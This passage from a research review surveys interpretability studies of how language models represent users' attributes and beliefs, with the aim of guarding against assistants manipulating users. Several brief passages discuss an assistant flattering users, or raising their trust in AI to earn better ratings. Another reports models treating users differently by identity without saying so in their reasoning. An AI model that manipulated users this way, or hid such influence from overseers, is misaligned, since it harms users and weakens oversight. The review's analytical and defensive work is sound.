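The editing experiments are more informative. The researchers adjusted the model's activations in 20 small steps until the decoder gave a chosen answer, put them back into the model, and checked whether its behaviour had changed to match. This worked for most attribute values when the decoder read from every layer. A decoder that read from one middle layer was about as accurate at reading but much worse at editing. The decoder's answers switched to the new value, but the model's behaviour changed far less. Training data also made a difference. A decoder trained on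 the original, more general LatentQA questions read some of the test conversations almost perfectly, but its edits had less effect than those of the decoder trained on SynthSys.

A decoder that is accurate on ordinary conversations can still be wrong about edited ones. With a preference variable, designers could see the reading change after an edit and wrongly conclude that the model now served a different preference.

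In another test, Choi and colleagues started from the network instead of the decoder. They traced which neurons influenced the country the model assigned to a user, and found sets of 14 for France, 26 for India and 8 for South Korea. Turning up the France neurons made the model more likely to fill in France as the user's country, and the decoder's answers matched this change fairly closely, although it had never been trained on such edits. This is good evidence that the decoder tracks something the model uses, at least for a user's country.

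A decoder of this kind is itself a large language model, with 8 billion parameters or more, so it does not meet Li and colleagues' requirement that the reading function be simple. It may be inferring the user's gender from traces of the text, much as a human reader would.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to limit this by narrowing what reaches the decoder. Their encoder has a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each a direction in the activations of Llama-3.1 8B, and passes on only the 16 most active concepts for each piece of text. The decoder never receives the original activations, and the encoder selects the concepts without access to the question, so they have to be useful for many questions.

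The encoder and decoder first learned from ordinary web pages. The researchers split each passage into three parts and trained the decoder to predict the last part using the concepts active in the middle part. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on SynthSys, holding out gender and age for testing. With enough web text, the system matched LatentQA on those two attributes, even though LatentQA reads the full activations. It did poorly when the researchers swapped in a dictionary that had learned its concepts separately, so the encoder and decoder need to learn together.

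The bottleneck also makes an answer easier to check, because an investigator can look up which concepts were active. For a user described as a woman, the active concepts included discussions of gender and words such as "her" and "girl". For a user with a male genetic predisposition, the relevant concepts were the names Jeff and Luis. These names help trace the answer, but they look more like associations with men than a record of who the user is.

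### Belief self-distillation

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, learn one compact vector that is meant to serve for both reading and editing. It has to contain enough about the user for a copy of the model that has never seen the conversation to answer questions about that person. The procedure has four steps:

1. Show the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user. Vary the wording and the order of the options, and average the probabilities that the model gives to each answer. For attribute a and conversation c, this gives a distribution b_a(c).
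2. Run the model on the conversation alone and take the activations h at the last position of one layer. A matrix A, the read map, compresses them into a user vector v = Ah.
3. Give a second copy of the model only the question. A matrix B, the write map, adds the user vector to this copy's activations, which become h′ + Bv.
4. Adjust A and B until the second copy's answers, b̂_a(c), match the first copy's.

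Both copies of the model stay fixed during training. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(b_a(c) ‖ b̂_a(c)), averaged over conversations and attributes. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as b̂_a(c) gives less probability to answers that b_a(c) favours. The second copy receives information about the conversation only through v, so v has to contain whatever information the answers depend on.

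Holmov and colleagues applied this to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using about 58,000 conversations. A little under half came from real chatbot users, and the rest were adversarial prompts that broadened the range of apparent users. The user vector has 128 numbers, one for every 32 activations it replaces.

They chose 13 attributes. Five are demographic or political: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The others are trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors, style of interaction, intent, complexity of reasoning, truth-seeking intent, emotional state and preferred kind of evidence.

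The labels come from the model's answers rather than from human annotators, which avoids confusing the person with the model's estimate of the person. However, the labels are only as stable as those answers. When the researchers reworded a question or reordered its options, between 72 and 78 per cent of the versions on average agreed with the most common answer.

Linear probes on the compressed user vector scored within four points of probes on the full activations. The baseline used random vectors rather than a classifier trained on the conversation text, so the wording alone may reveal much of what the probes recover.

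### What an edit changes

To edit an attribute, Holmov and colleagues subtract the average user vector for one value from the average for another and write the difference into the model through B. They then count how often the model's answers about the user flip to the new value. The table gives the percentage of answers that flip for three kinds of edit, each at its best strength.

| Model | Through the user vector | Through the raw activations | Random vector |
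|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78 | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 38 | 27 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44 | 21 | 15 |

The gap between 78 and 21 per cent on Llama is large, but the comparison was uneven. B was trained to change exactly these multiple-choice answers, while the edit to the raw activations used a plain difference of averages. Still, B did learn something about where to write, because in a control that kept the same user vectors but replaced B with a random write map, the edits did worse for 85 of 86 pairs of values on Llama, 62 on Qwen and 71 on OLMo.

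It is less clear whether B writes where the model would normally store such information. On Llama and OLMo, edit strengths went up to about twice the typical size of the activations. Edits that strong could work through the dormant pathways that Grant and colleagues warned about. Comparisons with random vectors can show that the direction matters, but they can't rule this out.

Most of the evidence also concerns the model's answers to questions about its user. Holmov and colleagues give examples of edits that changed a film recommendation or the protagonist of a story, and found that a model's estimate of a user's intent affects whether it refuses a request. For most of the 13 attributes, nobody has yet measured how much an edit changes the advice a user gets.

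Editing one attribute in Llama also flipped the answers about the other 12 attributes 37 per cent of the time on average. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since a person's education is evidence about their income. But a designer could not rely on this method to change an estimated preference without also changing the estimated beliefs.

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared conversations containing demographic cues with matched neutral ones in five models. The strength of an internal signal correlated with the change in the model's recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal for one cue often suppressed its influence better than telling the model to ignore demographics. Whether the other cues kept their influence depended heavily on the model and the attribute.

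Yan and colleagues also found that when several cues appeared together, the model's internal signals for them largely combined, but the changes in output did not simply add up. Designers therefore could not predict how a model will treat a user with several attributes just by reading each attribute correctly.

### Users who state things and users who show them

Many probing studies simulate a user by stating the relevant fact about them in the prompt. Holmov and colleagues tested whether probes trained this way work on natural conversations. They added sentences about the user, such as one saying that the user has little money, before 100 unrelated tasks and trained probes on the resulting activations. They then applied the probes to natural conversations labelled with the model's own answers about the user. They also did the reverse, training probes on the natural conversations and testing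 them on the constructed prompts. Scores are macro-F1, which combines false alarms and misses and weights rare and common values equally. Chance is about 0.34.

| Model | Trained on stated facts: tested on stated facts | Trained on stated facts: tested on natural conversations | Trained on natural conversations: tested on stated facts | Trained on natural conversations: tested on natural conversations |
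|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The fall from 0.99 to 0.43 is the clearest reason in this literature not to rely on probes trained only on artificial users. The 0.99 means little, because each value had only four fixed phrasings and the test used new tasks but not new phrasings. A probe could therefore score highly by recognising sentences from its training data. Holmov and colleagues conclude that stated facts and natural conversation can produce different representations of the user. The results fit that explanation, but probes that had only memorised the phrasings would also fail on natural conversations.

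For preferences, it seems wiser to start with natural conversations, even though the labels are harder to get, because the probes trained on them held up much better on stated facts. Writing thousands of prompts in which users announce what they want would be easier, but a probe trained on those prompts might be nearly perfect in the laboratory and close to useless for someone who doesn't say what they want, such as a user who says that any restaurant is fine.

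### A default user, partly shared between models

Within each of the three models, the user vectors point in much the same direction, with an average cosine similarity between 0.89 and 0.92 (1 means identical directions). Holmov and colleagues interpret the common part as a default user. The probes classify this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and benign, but only "benign" with high confidence. The mix of conversations probably shapes this default. If estimates of preferences also fall back on a default, an objective that relied on them would protect someone else's tastes when a person has revealed little about themselves.

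After the default is subtracted, different models arrange the same users in similar ways. Pairs of models averaged 0.75 on a measure of this similarity that runs from 0 to 1, against 0.01 for shuffled data. The researchers then fitted a rotation that carries user vectors from one model to another and tested it on conversations about which the two models disagreed. The receiving model's probe gave the sending model's estimate in 53 to 54 per cent of cases, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation.

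If models shared an arrangement, designers could reuse a reading method on a new model instead of starting again, but a success rate just over half is too low for that. All three models also answered the same questions about the same conversations, which may partly explain the resemblance.

### Who is asking

Outside researchers can't read the activations of most leading commercial models, but they can vary the user and see how the model's behavior changes. In *User Awareness in Frontier Models* (2026), Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 280 user identities, in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the American public. Claude saw the identity in an email address and a short memory note, as it might when someone uses Anthropic's coding assistant. The tasks were unrelated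 to the user's identity. In one, Claude estimated its chance of solving a difficult exam question.

The average effects were small. With well-known people in AI, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would do, and it rated its chance of solving a hard problem 1.5 points lower. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The invented colleagues shifted the results in the same direction but by less, so the employer seems to explain part of the effect and the name the rest.

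Some individuals had much larger effects. The identity of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, lowered Claude's confidence in its own behaviour by 5 points. Zhong and colleagues tried her identity on 24 models from six families, and confidence fell in 22, significantly in 16. When they ran all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, the effects were in the same direction, but different people had the largest effects.

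In the main Claude runs, the models' written reasoning referred to a recognisable user in only 0.84 per cent of trials, although the researchers could see only summaries of the reasoning for these models. Older models mentioned the user more often. With Askell's identity, GLM-4.6 did so in 64 per cent of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3 per cent, but Gemini 3.5 Flash, another recent model, did so in 63 per cent. Claude's confidence still shifted when the researchers turned reasoning off, but slightly less.

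Designers can learn only so much about a user model from text alone, because a model may treat users differently without mentioning it in its reasoning. They would have to look for a user variable in the activations. The study can't show that such a variable exists, because a learned association between certain names and cautious language would produce the same shifts. The models may also have learned that alignment researchers like hedged answers, which would be an inferred preference. Zhong and colleagues do not identify the cause.

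### How close any of this comes to a preference

A system could not change most of the attributes in these studies for its own benefit. During a conversation, a chatbot can't change a user's age, continent or level of education, so it has no instrumental control incentive over them. These attributes are useful for developing methods because researchers can check the answers, but they are among the things that least need protecting.

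A model can also use demographic estimates in place of preferences. When Holmov and colleagues lowered the model's estimate of a user's income, it recommended cheaper travel. The model may have inferred that the user wanted to save money, or it may simply associate low incomes with cheap trips. An assistant could serve people fairly well through such associations without representing what any of them wants.

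An assistant could manipulate some of the other attributes. It could plausibly make a user more trusting of AI or more forgiving of its mistakes, either of which might earn it better ratings, and it could also change the user's mood. Designers might well want to protect these attitudes and feelings, but they aren't preferences about how things turn out. Political orientation is closer to such a preference, since people on the left and the right want different outcomes, but they also disagree about facts, and a single label combines the two kinds of difference.

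Two of the 13 attributes describe something the user wants. Truth-seeking intent is whether the user wants the truth, confirmation or help persuading someone. Evidence preference is whether the user favours anecdotes, intuition, data or theory. An assistant could influence both, for instance by flattering people until they expect agreement. Research on sycophancy also examines whether models assume that a user wants validation. But both attributes concern the kind of reply the user wants, so an assistant couldn't use them to learn whether someone weighing up a job offer cares more about the salary or the free time.

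Researchers could ask about that directly, because belief self-distillation works with whatever questions they choose. They could ask the model which of the two a user would rather have, train A and B on its answers, and get a vector for the preference. But that vector might mostly represent something else. In the existing results, the directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of errors and a conversational style nearly coincided in all three models, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Together they were close to a single axis running from hostile users to friendly ones. A direction labelled "wants more free time" could likewise mostly represent users who sound tired.

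## How language models track what someone believes

Beliefs are easier to study than preferences, because a researcher can write a story that determines what each character knows. Psychologists use such stories to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. In a false-belief task, the reader learns something that a character doesn't. For example, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she isn't looking, a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, so Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk. In the matching true-belief version, Noor watches the swap and believes, correctly, that the pitcher contains almond milk.

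To answer questions about both Noor and the pitcher correctly, a language model has to track what she believes separately from the facts. Designers could find a variable for a mistaken user's belief only if the assistant tracked that belief separately too.

### Separate probes for the character and the reader

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for this separation inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, using stories like Noor's. They followed each story with a statement, for example that the pitcher contains oat milk, and recorded the activations of the model's attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the character would believe the statement and another to predict whether an all-knowing reader would.

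Many attention heads revealed the reader's answer. Most heads did no better than chance on the character's answer, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. Counting words would not easily produce that result, because whether the statement is true for Noor depends on the combination of what it claims and whether she saw the swap.

Zhu and colleagues then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate while the model answered questions about what characters believed. Steering along the direction for the character's belief had almost no effect. A direction from a probe trained on both labels together worked better. It pointed towards statements that the character believes are true but the reader believes are false. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for this model and for DeepSeek-7B.

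| Model | Steering | True belief | False belief | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B | Joint direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Joint direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering doubled Mistral's accuracy on false beliefs, and the model got both versions right far more often. It may already have distinguished the two versions, and steering may only have corrected a bias towards whatever was true. On DeepSeek, steering mostly exchanged one kind of error for another, because the model attributed more false beliefs even to characters who knew the truth. It got both versions right no more often than with random steering.

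The joint direction is the same for every story, so it can't record whether Noor believes the pitcher holds oat milk or almond milk. It only pushes the model towards answering as though the character were mistaken. It also responded to words describing the character's desires as well as to words about what she saw, so it may not distinguish what she wants from what she sees. The probes read activations after the model had processed a particular statement about the pitcher, so they don't show whether the model had inferred Noor's belief earlier.

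*Mechanist* (2026) describes a later attempt at this kind of control. It identifies two separable groups of attention heads, one for each of two kinds of belief state. Both groups emerge gradually during pretraining. Adjusting them improved the model's reasoning about beliefs and made at most 1.4 per cent of its previously correct answers wrong.

Success on such stories can be fragile. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, review work by Ullman, who found that models failed after small alterations that wouldn't change a person's answer. They also cite Bortoletto and colleagues, who found that models' internal representations of other people's beliefs also shifted when the prompt changed in ways that had no bearing on the belief. A probe could therefore show a change in a user's beliefs when only the system's instructions had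 changed.

### How a model retrieves Bob's belief

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* showed that models contain belief information and that steering affects their answers, but not how a model computes a belief. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced most of that computation in Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

Their stories each have two characters and two objects. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt states that characters form beliefs only about what they do or see, and instructs the model to answer "unknown" when a character has no belief. Bob believes that the bottle contains beer. If he didn't see Carla fill the cup, the right answer to what he believes it contains is "unknown".

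Prakash and colleagues call the mechanism a lookback, and it works much like a cloakroom ticket. The attendant pins half of the ticket to the coat, gives the owner the other half, and later matches the halves to find the coat. Similarly, attention makes two copies of a reference. One, the address, sits beside information called the payload, which may be useful later. The other, the pointer, goes to a later position in the text. When attention matches the pointer to the address, it brings the payload forward to the pointer's position.

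The references are ordering labels, which record whether a character, object or drink came first or second of its kind. For a question about Bob and the bottle, the model goes through four steps:

1. It labels Bob, the bottle and beer as first, and Carla, the cup and coffee as second.
2. It copies the labels for Bob and the bottle to the position of the word "beer", which already holds that drink's own label. This binds the character, object and drink together.
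3. At the end of the question, it uses the labels for Bob and the bottle as pointers. They match the addresses at "beer", and attention retrieves the label "first drink". This is the binding lookback.
4. It uses "first drink" as a new pointer, finds the drink with that label and retrieves the word "beer". This is the answer lookback.

To test these steps, Prakash and colleagues ran 80 pairs of stories through the model for each experiment and, within each pair, copied activations from one run into the other.

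The most convincing experiment concerns the answer lookback. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, her cup comes second and contains coffee. In the other story, the order is reversed and the drinks are new, so her cup comes first and contains tea. The researchers copied the activations from the final position of the question in the tea story to the same position in the coffee story. Copying them after layer 56 made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then it had retrieved the word. Copying them between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer".

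"Beer" is the wrong answer in both stories, so copying a word could not have produced it. It is the first drink in the original story, so the model should answer "beer" if the copied activations contained the label "first drink" and no word.

Two other experiments support the binding step. In one, the researchers reversed the order of the story's sentences and swapped the activations at the drink words, so that "beer" kept its meaning but carried the labels for second place. Between layers 33 and 38, the swap made the model answer with the other drink.

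In the other experiment, they swapped the activations at the characters and objects. When they held the drink words fixed, the answer switched at layers 20 to 34. When they let the drink words update, the answer stayed the same, because the addresses and pointers changed together and still matched.

### When one character sees another act

Prakash and colleagues then added sentences stating who could see whom. If Bob can observe Carla, he should know that the cup contains coffee. They proposed that the model creates a label for this relation at the sentence that states it, leaves an address there, and sends a pointer to the text that follows. They call this the visibility lookback.

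To test this, researchers took a story in which one character couldn't see the other's action and copied in activations from a story in which he could. The copying worked if the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Copying only the visibility sentence worked between layers 10 and 23, and copying only the question and answer positions worked after layer 31. In between, neither worked alone, but copying both together worked from layer 10 onwards. This pattern fits a lookback, because changing only the address or only the pointer in those middle layers leaves the two mismatched.

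The payload is less certain. It may be the observed character's label, which the model could then use to look up what that character did. Prakash and colleagues call this speculative because stories with only two characters aren't enough to determine what the model retrieves.

For most of these results, the researchers swapped the whole state at a position as well as a smaller learned part of it, so those results don't depend on the kind of flexible search that Sutter and colleagues warned about. Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. But the researchers analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, and the stories had a very regular format. No model they tried succeeded consistently on stories with three characters and visibility sentences.

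They also found preliminary signs of the mechanism in BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story. There the model used similar information at similar layers but stored it in different subspaces (sets of directions in its activations). So a designer who locates the belief computation in one kind of text might have to locate it again in another.

### One slot for beliefs and facts

In the restaurant stories, the model has to derive beliefs from what people do and see, but users often just state what they believe. Steele and colleagues tested both cases, with sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue" and stories in which Anna sees only one of two people paint it. In models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 families, they found that stated and derived beliefs largely share a subspace, which they call a value slot. In the base models, a subspace found using one kind of belief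 controlled the other with 74 to 97 per cent of the full effect.

The slot doesn't distinguish beliefs from facts. When a story said that Anna believed the cup was blue but it was really red, a subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief was 87 to 95 per cent as effective at changing answers about the cup's real colour. Steele and colleagues say the swap happens when the model answers, so the slot may only be where the model prepares a colour to output. Designers who protected the slot as a belief variable would also be protecting facts.

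The distinction between belief and truth depends on a different subspace at the end of the question, which Steele and colleagues call a router. They copied the router's activations from a story about a different object in a different colour into a question about Anna's cup. The answer switched between what Anna believed and what was true, but never became the other story's colour. The router therefore selects whose version the model reports without carrying the content of the answer, rather like Zhu and colleagues' joint direction.

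Deleting the router for beliefs during ordinary processing reduced OLMo-2's accuracy on belief questions from 96 per cent to zero, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. The router therefore probably does not work only through a normally dormant pathway. In one model, the router also worked when "believes" was replaced with "reckons" or "is convinced".

A simple probe trained on the activations at the colour words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct distinguished perfectly between colours from the clause about belief and colours from the clause about reality. The activations therefore contain this information, but the slot that controls the answer doesn't use it to choose between the two clauses.

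### Whether there is a standing belief to protect

Steele and colleagues conclude that the model rereads a value from the context when a question requires it, rather than keeping it in a dedicated store. If models generally treat beliefs this way, they may have no persistent variable for "what this user believes" and may only compute the answer when it is needed.

The model does store some information before the question arrives. In the restaurant story, the activations at "beer" already tie the drink to Bob and the bottle. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this is a sensible strategy when the question isn't available in advance, because the model can use the stored information when it processes later text. When neither character sees the other, this record comes close to being Bob's belief. When Bob watches Carla, the model has to combine records from different places, and in the experiments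 it did so at the question. The experiments can't show whether it would have combined them earlier if the story had continued, because the question came straight after the visibility sentences.

For a path-specific objective with a fixed-state baseline, retrieval on demand might be enough. Before each of the assistant's messages, designers could ask a copy of the model what the user believes about the topic. They would need to choose the questions in advance, because a person has too many beliefs to ask about them all, and the assistant could influence one that nobody asked about.

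They couldn't conclude that the model had already been using this estimate. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) raises a similar objection to a study by Luo and colleagues, in which a model picks a secret concept for a guessing game. Luo and colleagues branched the conversation at different turns, asked the model what it had picked, and treated the changing answers as a changing belief. But the model may not have made a choice earlier, and its answers may show only which concept it favours when asked. The objection applies equally to a model's estimate of a user. Asking what Ana believes could prompt a computation that the assistant never performs when it plans her evening. Researchers would have to show that the plan depends on the estimate.

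Retrieval also makes the model's estimate of a user's belief harder to edit. If designers overwrite the estimate at the end of a question, the user's original words are still in the conversation, and the model can attend to them again when it generates the next piece of text. To change the estimate throughout an answer, designers would have to keep intervening or alter the stored records.

When a belief changes, the model also has to retrieve the right version of it. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers often rely on retrieving fixed information from earlier text and can be unreliable at tracking a changing state. They can track one in very short stories, at least. Steele and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini 80 stories in which a character held a stated belief and then saw someone paint the object a different colour. The model adopted the new colour in 91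 per cent of cases. When the character didn't see the object being painted, the model kept the old colour in 84 per cent. Tracking beliefs is likely to be much harder in a long conversation where a user wavers or half accepts a correction.

### From characters to users

Nobody narrates what a user has seen, as a story does for its characters, and the assistant may not know the truth either. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?*, a blog post from December 2025, is the most direct attempt to test whether retrieval extends to users. It is a small study of one model, Qwen3-8B, with simulated users written by GPT-5-mini.

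The conversations concern 121 factual claims, many of them common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In an opening message, the simulated user implies that the claim is true, that it is false, or that they aren't sure. After three to six turns on other topics, the user asks a neutral question about the original subject. The experiment tested whether linear probes applied at the end of that question could recover the user's original belief for claims that hadn't appeared in training.

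| Quantity and setting | Probe accuracy (%) | Word-count accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| User's belief, opening message | 93.1 | 86.4 |
| User's belief, after the detour | 81.7 | 57.9 |
| Truth of the claim, opening message | 80.2 | 58.8 |
| Truth of the claim, after the detour | 78.3 | 54.5 |

The study then blocked attention from the final position to the opening message. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to 38–40 per cent, even with probes retrained under this condition, close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three options. Accuracy on the truth of the claim stayed above 80 per cent. The text in between could still attend to the opening message, but it apparently didn't pass the belief on to the final position in a form that a linear probe could read.

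We would expect this result if the model retrieves the user's belief, but the evidence that it represents belief is weaker than the gap between 81.7 and 57.9 per cent suggests. Word counts from the opening message alone gave 86.4 per cent. If attention only brought back traces of that wording, a probe could score 81.7 per cent without the model representing what the user believes. By Garg's standard, 86.4 per cent may be the fairer baseline, and the probe scores below it.

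Steering didn't help settle the question, because adding the difference between "user believes it" and "user rejects it" to the activations had no reliable effect on the answers. The directions for different claims were also almost unrelated, with cosine similarities of about 0.1 to 0.2, so a designer couldn't use one direction for all of a user's beliefs. According to the post, the masking experiment doesn't prove that no persistent state exists, and activation patching, which would have been a stronger causal test, didn't work reliably.

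Behavioural studies provide more evidence about how models track users' beliefs, though they can't show where a belief is stored. *BASIS* (2026) finds that models generally infer a user's beliefs more accurately from longer interactions. It also tested whether Qwen3-8B gave better solutions when it received predictions of the user's beliefs, drawn partly from other models. After ten turns of conversation, these predictions raised its score from 47.5 to 54.3. Qwen3-8B may therefore not make full use of what a conversation reveals about its user.

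*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest reason not to treat characters and users alike. Models correctly handled 80.7 per cent of false beliefs held by a third person, but only 54.4 per cent of those the speaker introduced with "I believe". A later published version tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT*, the most recent models were over 90 per cent reliable at judging whether facts were true, but still had difficulty with beliefs introduced by "I believe that".

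The models may have failed despite having the information. Training encourages assistants to correct users' mistakes, so a model might represent a false belief accurately but correct it when asked only to acknowledge it. The models tested are also old. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models match people on many theory-of-mind tests, but most of those tests are about characters.

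I expect retrieval to carry over to users, because it relies on attention's general ability to find earlier text. The particular subspaces probably won't, since they differed even between two sets of stories. It is also unclear whether models update their estimate of a user's belief after telling the user something. The closest parallel in the stories is Bob watching Carla fill the cup, except that the assistant would be in Carla's position and its own message would change what the user believes. This is the experiment that matters most for a policy baseline, and the blog post leaves it for future work.

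## Telling a user's beliefs from their desires

Suppose an assistant is advising Mei, who is about to put her savings into a volatile asset. If it shows her the asset's record of losses and she decides not to buy, it has changed her beliefs, and most designers would want to give it credit for that. If it gave her a taste for gambling, it would have changed her desires, and designers may want it to have no incentive to do so. Both kinds of influence show up in whether Mei buys.

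A variable that mixes beliefs and desires, such as one for how keen Mei is to buy, would work badly for the designers. If they protected it, the assistant would get no reward for an honest warning. Leaving it unprotected would allow that reward, but the assistant could then also earn reward by making her enjoy risk.

Having separate variables for beliefs and desires would solve only part of the problem. An objective that allows a system to change a user's beliefs rewards it for doing so by any means, including telling Mei that a risky asset is safe. Designers would still need another check on honesty.

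### Two explanations for one purchase

Inverse planning is a way of working backwards from what people do to what they think and want. Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, trace it to work by Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum from 2011. An observer assumes that people act sensibly given their beliefs and desires, and asks which beliefs and desires would make an action sensible. For an action a, a belief b and a desire d:

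P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) P(b) P(d)

The left side is the probability of a particular belief and desire once the observer has seen the action. P(a | b, d) is the chance that someone with that belief and desire would act this way. P(b) and P(d) are the probabilities the observer started with, and multiplying them assumes that beliefs and desires are independent. The symbol ∝ means the observer rescales the results to add up to 1.

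Mei may think the asset is safe or risky, and she may want safety or risk. Suppose the observer starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 25 per cent, and that Mei buys 80 per cent of the time when she thinks the asset matches what she wants and never buys otherwise. A purchase rules out the two mismatched combinations. This leaves a 50 per cent chance that she thinks the asset is safe and wants safety, and a 50 per cent chance that she thinks it is risky and wants risk. The observer's estimate of what she wants is still 50/50, and more purchases of the same kind won't change it, because both types of buyer behave identically.

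To break the tie, the observer can change Mei's belief by telling her that the asset is risky. Suppose a buyer who wanted safety would still buy with probability 0.1, and one who wanted risk would buy with probability 0.9. If Mei buys again, the weights are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for wanting safety and 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for wanting risk, which rescale to 10 and 90 per cent.

This calculation assumes that Mei believes the warning. Suppose half of the buyers who want safety distrust warnings and would also buy again with probability 0.9. After the second purchase, the chance that she wants safety would then be 36 per cent instead of 10 per cent.

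The observer did learn from the first purchase how Mei's belief was related to her desire. If the observer then found out that she thought the asset was safe, they could conclude that she wanted safety, which the belief alone would not have shown. The same relationship makes it hard to train separate probes for belief and desire. In conversations with people who have bought the asset, nearly everyone who thinks it is safe will also want safety, so a probe trained on either label will predict the other. Researchers would need to include users who break this pattern, such as someone who thinks the asset is safe and turns it down as too dull.

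### What no amount of watching settles

In Mei's case, the observer knew how people with each belief and desire tend to act. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer without that knowledge. They describe a person by a reward function R, which records how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases, including the effects of false beliefs. The observer knows the person's policy π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and looks for a planner and reward function such that p(R) = π.

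Any reward function can explain a user's behavior when paired with the right planner, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and outputs the user's policy, π. So even an observer who could predict everything the user will ever do couldn't rule out any account of what the user wants. Watching a perfectly rational person in enough different environments can resolve some older ambiguities about rewards, but it doesn't resolve this one, which comes from not knowing the planner.

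The difficulty of telling a user's beliefs from their desires also matters for anyone who acts on a guess about them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem about corrupted rewards that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever an AI system does, there is some reward function under which its regret (how far it falls short of the best it could have done) is at least half of the largest regret possible.

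Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Since anyone who has the pair can calculate π by applying p to R, no pair can be much simpler than π itself. They give three absurd pairs that come close to this limit:

- The person values nothing, and the planner outputs π regardless.
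- The person values doing exactly what she does at each moment, and the planner picks whatever has the highest immediate reward.
- The person values avoiding exactly what she does, and the planner picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any account we would find reasonable, with real goals and human biases, takes a longer program than these. The reasonable account also has a mirror image that is about as simple, in which Mei dislikes everything we think she likes and reliably acts against her own interests, because reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program. An assistant that adopted the mirror image would work against her in everything it did.

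The argument about simplicity is partly informal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the reasonable account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann defend their claim only for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has defined precisely. The earlier result, that every reward function fits some planner, doesn't depend on the choice of language.

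These limits on inference mean that a network can predict behaviour well without separating beliefs from desires, though they don't determine what a trained network contains. A recommender trained only on clicks could store something like π itself, with no part that represents readers' tastes separately from their opinions.

### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", assumptions about the reward function or the planner that can't be learned from observation. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

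Existing methods for inferring rewards from behaviour already make such assumptions. The most common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning that the probability of their choosing an action rises exponentially with its value. This allows for occasional mistakes but not systematic ones, so someone who oversleeps every morning would seem to want to be late. Evans and colleagues instead built in specific biases, such as not planning far enough ahead, and inferred them together with the person's preferences. Another approach treats biases as the best use of limited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is very hard to apply in practice and assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

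They also use the split between planner and reward to define manipulation. A system may be manipulating someone if it pushes her towards situations in which she acts badly by her own reward function. The designers of Mei's assistant would want to rule out something close to this, but they can apply the definition only after deciding what Mei's reward function is.

What people say also provides information. Mei might mention that she lies awake worrying about losses. In principle, a statement is another action, and a strange enough planner could produce it regardless of what she wanted, so the observer also has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which is fairly safe in ordinary conversation. Language models also learn from a huge amount of text in which people explain one another's behaviour by what they believe and want, so they may learn to separate beliefs from desires the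 way people usually do. This gives interpretability researchers a better chance with language models than with a recommender trained on clicks, though a model that learned the distinction from people would probably repeat their mistakes about one another.

### A simulated pedestrian with a belief and a desire

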